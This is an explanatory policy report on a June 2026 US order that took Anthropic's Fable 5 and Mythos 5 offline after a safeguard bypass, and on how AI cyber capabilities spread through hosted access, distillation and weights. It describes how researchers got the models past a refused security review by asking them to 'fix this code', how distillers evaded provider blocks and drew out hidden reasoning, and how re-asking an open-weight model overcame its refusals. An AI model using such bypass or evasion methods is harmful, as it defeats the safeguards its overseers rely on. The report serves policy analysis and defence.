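# Incremental and irreversible views of AI cyber risk: does a capability lead survive once the capability has spread?

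## The June 2026 order against two AI models and the two views behind the dispute

AI models that write software can also search it for mistakes. By 2026 the strongest models were so good at this that governments and developers had to decide who could use them. One view is that restricting a single model achieves little, because rival models can do the same things or soon will. The opposing view is that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of harm may act too late. The dispute became urgent in June 2026, when an order from the US Commerce Department led the American developer Anthropic to take its two newest models offline for about two and a half weeks.

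### What such a model does, and some terms

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone make a program do what its makers never intended. For example, a program might set aside memory for a hundred characters of a user's name but never check whether the name is longer. The extra characters then overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can take control of the machine. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of such a flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

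Skilled people find vulnerabilities by reading code, guessing where it might fail and trying inputs until something breaks. A capable model can do the same work on many programs at once, and the best models can combine several flaws into a complete attack. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations "with minimal human input". Defenders want much of this ability too, because they must find a flaw before they can repair it.

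A developer or country has a capability lead when its models can do something that rivals' models cannot yet do. Diffusion is the spread of that capability to others, by any route, and it depends heavily on how people get access to the model. With hosted access, the model runs on its provider's computers and users send it requests over the internet, so the provider can monitor their use or cut it off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the numerical parameters the model learned in training, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Some of a hosted model's ability can still spread through distillation, in which a rival sends the model a great many questions and trains another model on the answers.

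Providers also build safeguards against misuse into their models. A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. A narrow bypass unlocks one such behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them.

### From the executive order to the shutdown

Anthropic's first model of this kind, Claude Mythos, appeared in April 2026. The company gave it only to vetted organisations so that they could fix their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. This kind of restricted release is known as trusted access.

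On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, would decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before passing it to other trusted partners. Trump stated in section 3(c) that nothing in the scheme authorised mandatory licensing of new models.

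A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two are one underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was for the general public, and much of its protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like harmful cyber work. Anthropic set these to also block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past the classifiers would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

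Around the same time, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 and found a way to prompt it past its safeguards. It identified software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the finding reached the White House partly by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about an unrelated subject. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading developers' models, not only Anthropic's.

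On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models, with a deadline of 90 minutes according to Herrera and Nolan. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which arrived at 5:21 pm, required Anthropic to get a government licence before giving any foreign person access to either model, anywhere in the world. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" means anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, so the requirement applied to people living in the country and some of Anthropic's own staff. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for a requirement this broad. Lawyers dispute whether access to a hosted model is an export.

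Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality on the spot, so it shut both models off for every customer, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They were offline by 10 pm. A US official's later account to Axios, in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), suggests that the worldwide shutdown was intended and not just a side effect of an order about foreigners. According to the official, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models down, and Lutnick answered that this was the goal.

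### What set off the order

Amazon's finding is the best supported of the reported triggers for the order. Anthropic confirms that the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report, and administration officials cite the report as the reason, though Amazon declined to discuss its conversations with the government. The accounts differ on which model was jailbroken. An official told Axios on the day of the order that it was Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026), while Anthropic says it was Fable 5.

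In the letter itself, Lutnick gave a broader reason, the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The Harvard Law Review essay points out that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses he meant.

Two further reports, both thinly sourced, concern who already had access to Mythos. The first, from *The Washington Post*, relied on two anonymous White House officials, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*. According to the officials, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that were to receive Mythos, which the administration approved, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South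 Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. The second report comes from a source close to Anthropic, who told Herrera and Nolan that the government had asked the company several weeks earlier to cut off a global telecommunications firm, and that Anthropic quickly did. Some news reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China, and South Korea's three major operators all denied involvement.

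The *Post* also reported that the administration had been considering export controls for several weeks, and that the NSA was pressing for them before Fable 5 came out. If that is right, Amazon's finding prompted a step that officials were already considering.

The other report, which rests on one anonymous person, is weaker still. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) wrote that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, which raised the prospect of distillation. It was unclear which group was involved or how it got in. Anthropic told Albergotti that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass. This may or may not be the same suspicion as the one about the South Korean company.

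### The government's account and Anthropic's

David Sacks gave the most detailed public statement of the government's case in a post about Anthropic on X on 13 June. He was no longer the White House's AI and crypto czar, having announced in late March that he was leaving. Reuters reported the announcement, and an administration official confirmed it to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. When he wrote the post, he was co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee, although Axios still described him as the White House's chief AI adviser. He presented his account as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so it is partly second-hand.

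According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. The administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. The government then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction as soon as Anthropic patched the bypass.

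An anonymous official gave Axios a somewhat different rationale. The official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, perhaps within a few weeks. This is an argument for buying time, so patching Fable 5 would not address it. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an official also complained that Anthropic had released the model knowing it could be jailbroken.

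Anthropic's version conflicts with this at several points. The company says the government explicitly approved the release of Fable 5. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that officials had given no sign before Friday's warning that they saw a threat to national security. In its statement that night, Anthropic wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It also wrote that it had said at launch that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to bypasses. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release a new one. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in statute.

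The two sides disagreed about who warned whom and, more fundamentally, about what the bypass gave access to. Sacks thought it gave access to a cyberweapon and was therefore serious. Anthropic said it exposed no capability unique to Mythos, since its own tests had found that weaker models could do the same, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. A US official told Axios that the government had also run tests, but gave no results that would settle the matter.

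### The return of the models

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse. The official who spoke to Axios said that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and demanded more. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong and still wanted this gap closed. However, the official is anonymous, and Anthropic was relaunching its product when it gave its account.

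On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His second letter, which Axios quoted in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5, which was built for the public and has more safeguards than Mythos 5, remained restricted and offline.

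Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations while talks continued about access for the other Glasswing partners. Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards and report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier that, by Anthropic's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests as a result.

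Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. He gave no criteria for doing so, which the law firm Spencer Fane objects to in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The firm was not neutral, because it had represented Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that sued over the order and dropped the case once access returned. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026).

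### An incremental-risk test or a capability-based trigger

On 18 June, while the models were still offline, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick what standard he had applied. Rep. Liccardo's office published their letter as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). In one of its twelve questions, they asked whether the capability of concern was unique to one developer or model, or was also present in models that remained unrestricted, including open-weight ones. How much the answer matters depends on which of two rules is chosen. Joseph Hoefer, a government-relations strategist, had set out both rules in Tech Policy Press on 15 June.

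In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) describes an incremental-risk approach, in which officials ask whether a model materially expands what an adversary could do with tools already available elsewhere. If similar capability is already widespread, restricting one more model that has it denies a determined adversary very little but still burdens American firms and their allies. Officials would therefore restrict only capabilities that are really new, which would make restrictions fairly rare. Hoefer reads Anthropic's defence as essentially an argument of this kind. The fuller form of the incremental-risk view also takes into account what attackers will soon be able to do, so even a real capability lead matters less if rivals are about to match it.

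Under a capability-based trigger, the presence of a sensitive capability justifies restriction, whether or not other models have it too. Anthropic's comparison with other models would therefore be irrelevant. Nearly every leading model can do something that a government might call sensitive, so the rule could apply very widely. Hoefer thinks the case for it is harder to dismiss than its critics admit. The main argument is the irreversibility view, which rests on one claim: "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". A government can lift a licence requirement that turns out to be a mistake, as Lutnick did within three weeks, but on this view it has no comparable way to correct a mistaken release. The capability may spread while officials are still trying to prove that a model adds something new, so a government that wants to prevent irreversible harm may reasonably restrict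 first.

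## How a cyber capability spreads and which transfers can be undone

Whether anyone can undo the spread of a capability depends on what the recipient has, which differs a good deal by route. Access to models was easy to reverse in June 2026. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of Lutnick's letter, and it switched Fable 5 back on once he withdrew the controls. But the shutdown did not remove the exploit code that Fable 5 had already written for Amazon's researchers.

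| Route | What the recipient gets | What the originator can still do | Does withdrawal restore the earlier position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Answers to requests | Monitor use, tighten safeguards, ban users, shut the model down | In part: use ends, but the recipient keeps the answers |
| Distillation | A separate model with some of the original's abilities | Block further copying | No, though the copying stops |
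| Theft of weights | The whole model | Protect the next model | No |
| Publication of weights | The whole model, for anyone who wants it | Withhold later versions | No |
| Independent development | Nothing from the originator | Nothing, though governments can restrict inputs such as chips | No, because there is nothing to withdraw |
| Spread of findings | Knowledge of a flaw, or a working exploit | Help the software's maker repair the flaw | No, but a repair can make the finding useless |

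### Hosted access

Users of a hosted model receive only its answers. The provider keeps the model, so once Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, no customer could send either one another request. The shutdown undid the 9 June release as far as new use was concerned.

The provider cannot take back answers the model has already given. An attacker who spent those three days collecting exploits could have kept using them throughout the shutdown.

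Cutting off one user is also harder than cutting off everybody. The June shutdown worked so completely because it applied to every user. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, and a customer who loses one account can often return through another account or a reseller.

Shutting a model down also does harm, some of which may outlast the shutdown. *Model Panic*, from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that the 18 days offline helped Chinese developers of cheaper open-weight models. It also argues that the episode revealed a government "kill switch", which makes other countries less willing to depend on American AI. The institute is arguing against restrictions in general. Its second point seems more plausible, since foreign customers who went through one sudden shutdown have reason to plan for another.

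### Distillation

Distillation also begins with answers from a hosted model, but the rival uses them to train its own model. The rival never gets the original's weights, and the copy is usually patchy because the training covers only what the questions covered. The provider can stop the copying by blocking the accounts, but the rival keeps the model it has already trained. If the rival then publishes that model's weights, anyone can download an ability copied from a paid service.

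On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models, or training their own models on the American models' outputs, on an industrial scale. The six are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies said the distillation had involved billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) over millions of exchanges since late 2024. They called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI development strategy. They alleged that DeepSeek had generated training data with four versions of Claude, two of Google's Gemini, five of ChatGPT and xAI's Grok 4. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and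 K3 models.

The advisory also suggests that such campaigns are hard to block. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the operators used fraudulent accounts, cloud providers and resellers that strip out identifying data, and a grey market of relay services called transfer stations. When a provider blocked one path, the operators' systems automatically switched to another. To draw out the step-by-step reasoning that providers keep hidden, some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had just given.

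Anthropic had tried a covert defence against distillation when it launched Fable 5. If its systems flagged a user as a suspected distiller, they could degrade or alter the answers without telling the user, WinBuzzer (2026) reported. A distiller who gets a refusal will try another account, whereas one who gets a subtly worse answer may train on it. But a researcher flagged by mistake would not know that the answers had been changed either. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the approach "shockingly hostile", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*.

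Anthropic first defended the limits to Fortune (2026), saying they avoided helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". It then reversed its position, apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". From that week, it would visibly send flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, as it already did with flagged cyber and biology requests. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

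Three months later the three agencies recommended something close to what Anthropic had given up. They suggested that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without saying so, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer who gets worse answers with no way of knowing. The exception for researchers helps only if a provider can identify them, and the hidden limits had caused trouble in June for much the same reason.

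### How much distillation explains

If the agencies are right about the accounts, models and routes involved, they have good evidence of large-scale copying. It is less clear how much of China's progress the copying explains. The agencies point out that DeepSeek's famous training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of the data it obtained through distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had written in an April memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (2026), Tom Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, also describes distillation as a cheap way to improve weaker models, but he doubts that the government's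 plan will worry the Chinese labs.

However, a token count doesn't show how much the copied answers improved a company's model. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without them. The agencies acknowledge that distillation is also an ordinary research technique, so finding it in a company's methods is not surprising in itself. The accusers also have interests at stake, since the American developers compete with the companies they accuse and the agencies speak for a government in a technology race with China. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

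The amount copied matters, as the case of Fable 5 shows. The public could use the model for three days in June and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot had announced that it would publish Kimi K3's weights at the end of July. Even if Moonshot copied Fable 5 as alleged, it had only weeks to use the results, so they probably affected only the later stages of K3's training. Copying from the other 17 models could have gone on for much longer.

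Some of the apparent copying may instead be trade. Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese labs, which use it to power their models. Another essay in Lawfare, a site on law and national security, rejects the premise that the United States can stay ahead by denying its best models to rivals.

This dispute matters for the incremental-risk view. If rivals catch up mainly through distillation, they will soon match a model partly because it was released, and a restriction would delay both them and their customers. If they catch up mainly through their own work, a restriction would achieve much less. One test is how quickly rivals match Claude Mythos, the April model that Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations, since distillers would have had far less access to it. The test is only partial, because they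 could still have learned from its public successors.

According to CyberScoop and The Next Web, the advisory is mostly about general skills such as coding, reasoning and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. A model that is good at these is likely to be better at finding vulnerabilities, but neither outlet lists exploit-writing among the skills the companies extracted.

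### Stolen and published weights

A thief who copies the weights gets far more than a distiller does. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the weights combined with the model's architecture are the entire functioning model. Many of the safeguards would not be copied with the weights. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run the model without its classifiers, which are separate systems that Anthropic runs, and Anthropic could not see how the thief used the model or switch it off.

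A stolen model does not necessarily spread widely. A government that stole one would have good reason to keep it secret, and would need enough computers to run it. The lead over that government would be gone, but other attackers might gain nothing. Even so, the owner could not recover the copy and might not know it existed.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets the model at once. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, writes that the developer of a closed model can detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards as people find holes in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model. Once the weights are published, AISI writes, "these options are lost permanently". Anyone can remove the safeguards and pass copies on, and nobody can monitor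 a person who runs the model privately. The developer can still run classifiers on its own hosted version but cannot make anyone else run them.

Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, travels with the weights, but AISI says that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. Sometimes repeating a request is enough. When DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers asked again a few times until it complied. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) also write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models in general cannot be recalled and that users can get past their built-in safeguards through further training or jailbreaks.

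The cost of running a published model offers limited protection. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far, and the cost of running it privately will differ, but almost anyone could afford a price that low.

Permanence is a reason for many users to choose an open-weight model. AISI counts it as a benefit that no provider can change or discontinue a model that someone depends on. Because of the same permanence, a developer who offers this benefit cannot shut off misuse.

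Banning a dangerous open-weight model would not retrieve the copies people already have, and a capable attacker abroad needs only one copy. Some people still think governments should restrict these models. The usual objection, which the AI reporter Tony Peng makes in a passage quoted in a Tech Policy Press article, is that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop only law-abiding users. The article compares this objection to the argument that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. The comparison is partly fair, since a ban could make a model less convenient for casual attackers.

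### Independent development and the spread of findings

A rival that builds the capability itself takes nothing from the first developer, except perhaps the knowledge that it can be done, so the first developer has nothing to withdraw. Even deleting its own model would not affect the rival's. Governments can try to slow the rival by restricting what it needs, especially advanced chips, but they have to do so before the rival succeeds.

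This route is hard to separate from distillation in practice. A company may do most of its own research and also train on some copied answers. An outsider who sees only the finished model cannot easily tell how much each contributed.

A model's findings can spread without the model. Its description of a flaw in a widely used program may fit on a page, and a person with no access to AI can read and use it. Withdrawing the model does not remove what it has already written. An essay in Just Security, a journal of law and security, argues that model outputs are a national security problem in their own right, whatever restrictions a government puts on the model's weights.

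Attackers keep what they learn about a vulnerability, but the software's maker can repair it, and the exploit then fails on every machine that has the repair. The damage from an early leak of findings may therefore be temporary. An early leak of the weights is harder to undo, because the attacker can use the model to find new flaws after each repair.

### Whether a query to a hosted model is an export

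Lawyers disagree about the June order because export law traditionally governs things that pass to a foreigner, and a foreigner who queries a hosted model receives only an answer.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain transactions. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Lutnick relied on two provisions in this letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence where the military-intelligence risk, which Lutnick cited, is unacceptable. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models'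 offensive abilities give this fear a factual basis. But section 744.22(b) concerns particular countries, and Lutnick applied it to every foreign person.

Either provision also requires the government to show that something controlled has been exported. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt so far, but it did not treat a conversation with a model as an export. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the rule applied to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

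Commerce's own earlier positions are a bigger difficulty. Its Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website at the end of June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In 2023, the bureau said it was concerned that China could rent computing power it was not allowed to buy, and recognised that its chip rules did not then cover such rentals (quoted in National Law Review).

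The government's best reply starts from the fact that export controls have always covered intangible things. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, sets out this case in one half of *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, where an advanced AI model is exactly the sort of dual-use capability the controls exist to govern. The Harvard Law Review essay predicts that Commerce will add an argument from distillation: if a foreign lab can rebuild much of a model from its answers, then letting the lab query the model amounts to handing over the technology, which the regulations call a "release".

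The essay rejects this view, arguing by analogy with ordinary software that the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a release. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly cannot. A skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from the object code, yet the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The essay adds that in 2016 the bureau said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

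The analogy is persuasive for an ordinary user, who sends a few requests and could not rebuild anything from the replies. It is less persuasive for a company that sends millions of requests to train a competing model, and the September advisory gives much better evidence of this practice than the government had made public in June. That evidence would support a control on bulk querying by suspected distillers, but not a rule that every foreigner needs a licence before sending a single request.

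Another theory, which the essay attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats a model's individual answers as the export. A working exploit, for example, might count as information necessary to develop something that the regulations already control. The user receives the answer, so there is no dispute about release. It fits the danger better than Lutnick's approach, because the exploit does the harm and remains after a shutdown. But the government would have trouble relying on this theory, because Lutnick's letter was about the models rather than particular outputs, most of which did not yet exist.

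The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in Congress at the end of June, would fill part of the gap by authorising the bureau to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks this power today. The bill supports the same conclusion as the bureau's own opinions, but less strongly, because legislators sometimes pass laws just to remove doubt.

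Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order as beyond the government's authority. It dropped the suit before the court decided whether a query is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that every company building on American AI still faces the threat of "arbitrary disruption". Commerce could use the same theory again, and the next company to receive such a letter would have no ruling to rely on.

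### Where export controls can still work

Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer who now works on AI policy at the Law Reform Institute, argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls reach their limit when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer then loses control of them. He says export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints.

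Existing law generally gives a government more control over a model before publication than after. The export regulations exempt software that is already in wide circulation, so a government that waits until after publication may lose both legal and practical control of a model. A closed model's weights are identifiable, and somebody has to copy or send them. Giving a foreigner access to them is probably a release even under the Harvard Law Review essay's narrow reading. Chips are physical goods, and the bureau has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Rented computing power is harder to control because of the gap that the bureau acknowledged in 2023. Dagher would also control training data, and thinks existing law already lets the government stop American firms from selling it to Chinese labs.

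These controls apply to American suppliers, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The United States can make it harder for Z.AI or Moonshot to train the next model, but its export licensing does not cover either company publishing its own weights.

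## The argument that risk is small when rivals can match a model

In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 by arguing that the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models. Researchers had made the general form of this argument two years earlier, in a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. A language model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so may a web search. They found that most studies warning of misuse did not clearly establish the marginal risk of open models. Some of them had made the same recommendation in an earlier policy brief, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises.

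Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk without the model, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence of what the model adds, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies against these steps and found six of them incomplete. They added that the incomplete studies were insufficient to show an increased risk, though not necessarily wrong.

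### From added risk to a decision

The added risk is the difference between two quantities:

added risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the harm from each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. The second quantity is the baseline, and the risk estimate depends a good deal on which one the analyst chooses. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones. For a hosted model like Fable 5, the baseline could be what attackers can do with today's other models, or what they will be able to do with the models available in six months.

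The added risk also differs by attacker. A model that turns an amateur into a competent hacker may add almost nothing for an intelligence agency that already employs excellent hackers. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, found that the forum's members focus their safety frameworks on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones, who may be able to do the most harm.

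The next step is to subtract from the added risk the harm a restriction would do to defenders, who would lose a tool for finding and repairing flaws. The added risk should include only what attackers gain, so that the defenders' loss isn't counted twice. The government should then restrict the model only if the remainder is substantial.

Suppose that without the model, amateurs cause $20 million of damage a month, professional criminals $50 million and state agencies $30 million, a total of $100 million. With it, they cause $30 million, $60 million and $31 million, so the model adds $21 million. A restriction that prevents this added damage but costs defenders $8 million has a net benefit of $13 million a month. Now suppose that anyone can already download a nearly equal model, which raises the baseline to $29 million, $58 million and $31 million. The original model then adds only $3 million.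 The restriction also costs defenders less, because they can use the free model too, but if switching costs them $4 million, the restriction does slightly more harm than good.

Kapoor and colleagues supplied only the first part of this calculation. They wrote that their framework was too incomplete to guide release decisions, since it could not weigh a model's benefits against its added risk or account for what would be lost by withholding it. They worked through one cyber case, the automated detection of vulnerabilities, and judged the added risk of open-weight models to be low. They knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with such models, and attackers already had other automated tools. But they made this judgment in February 2024, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not dramatically change the balance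 between attack and defence. Their method is still useful, but their judgment is too old to settle anything about Mythos.

### How Anthropic and its supporters made the case

In a statement on 12 June, the night of the order, Anthropic wrote that the technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. On 30 June it named its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 as models that could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 had. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and all eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Kimi K2.7.

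If these results are right, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers very little of what Amazon had found. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how much help the testers gave. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time.

Anthropic then proposed a scale for the severity of a bypass, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four criteria:

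- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how much human effort it takes to turn the bypass into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could obtain the technique.

Capability gain, the first criterion on Anthropic's scale for rating bypasses, applies the incremental-risk view to a single bypass. A bypass scores low if widely available tools can already do what it unlocks, however alarming the behaviour looks. Anthropic offered the scale partly because governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass.

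Katie Moussouris, who founded a company that coordinates the reporting and repair of vulnerabilities, gave the most detailed outside account of Amazon's paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus for a security review, which Fable 5 declined to do. They got further by telling the models to "fix this code", then converted the answers by hand, in several steps, into scripts for testing the repairs.

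Moussouris thinks this was ordinary defensive work. A script that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw in the old code, so the same script can serve as a test or as the start of an attack. She argues that no developer could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The extra false alarms from Anthropic's new classifier partly support her argument. Moussouris was not neutral, because Anthropic had shown her the paper privately and she was campaigning against the order, but she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper.

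She also signed the open letter that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised against the order that weekend. The letter was addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. It had over 40 signatures by the evening of Sunday 14 June (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*) and nearly 150 two days later (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The signatories wrote that models of the Mythos class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. SC Media reported that they asked for rules made democratically and based on scientific evidence, with restrictions kept to the minimum that public safety needs. They also wanted companies to have "appropriate time" to fix a problem under any enforcement (quoted in Defense One,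 2026), compared with the 90 minutes Anthropic had.

SC Media also reported criticism of the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, complained that some signatories had earlier described Mythos as a threat and were now playing it down. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security start-up, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos anyway.

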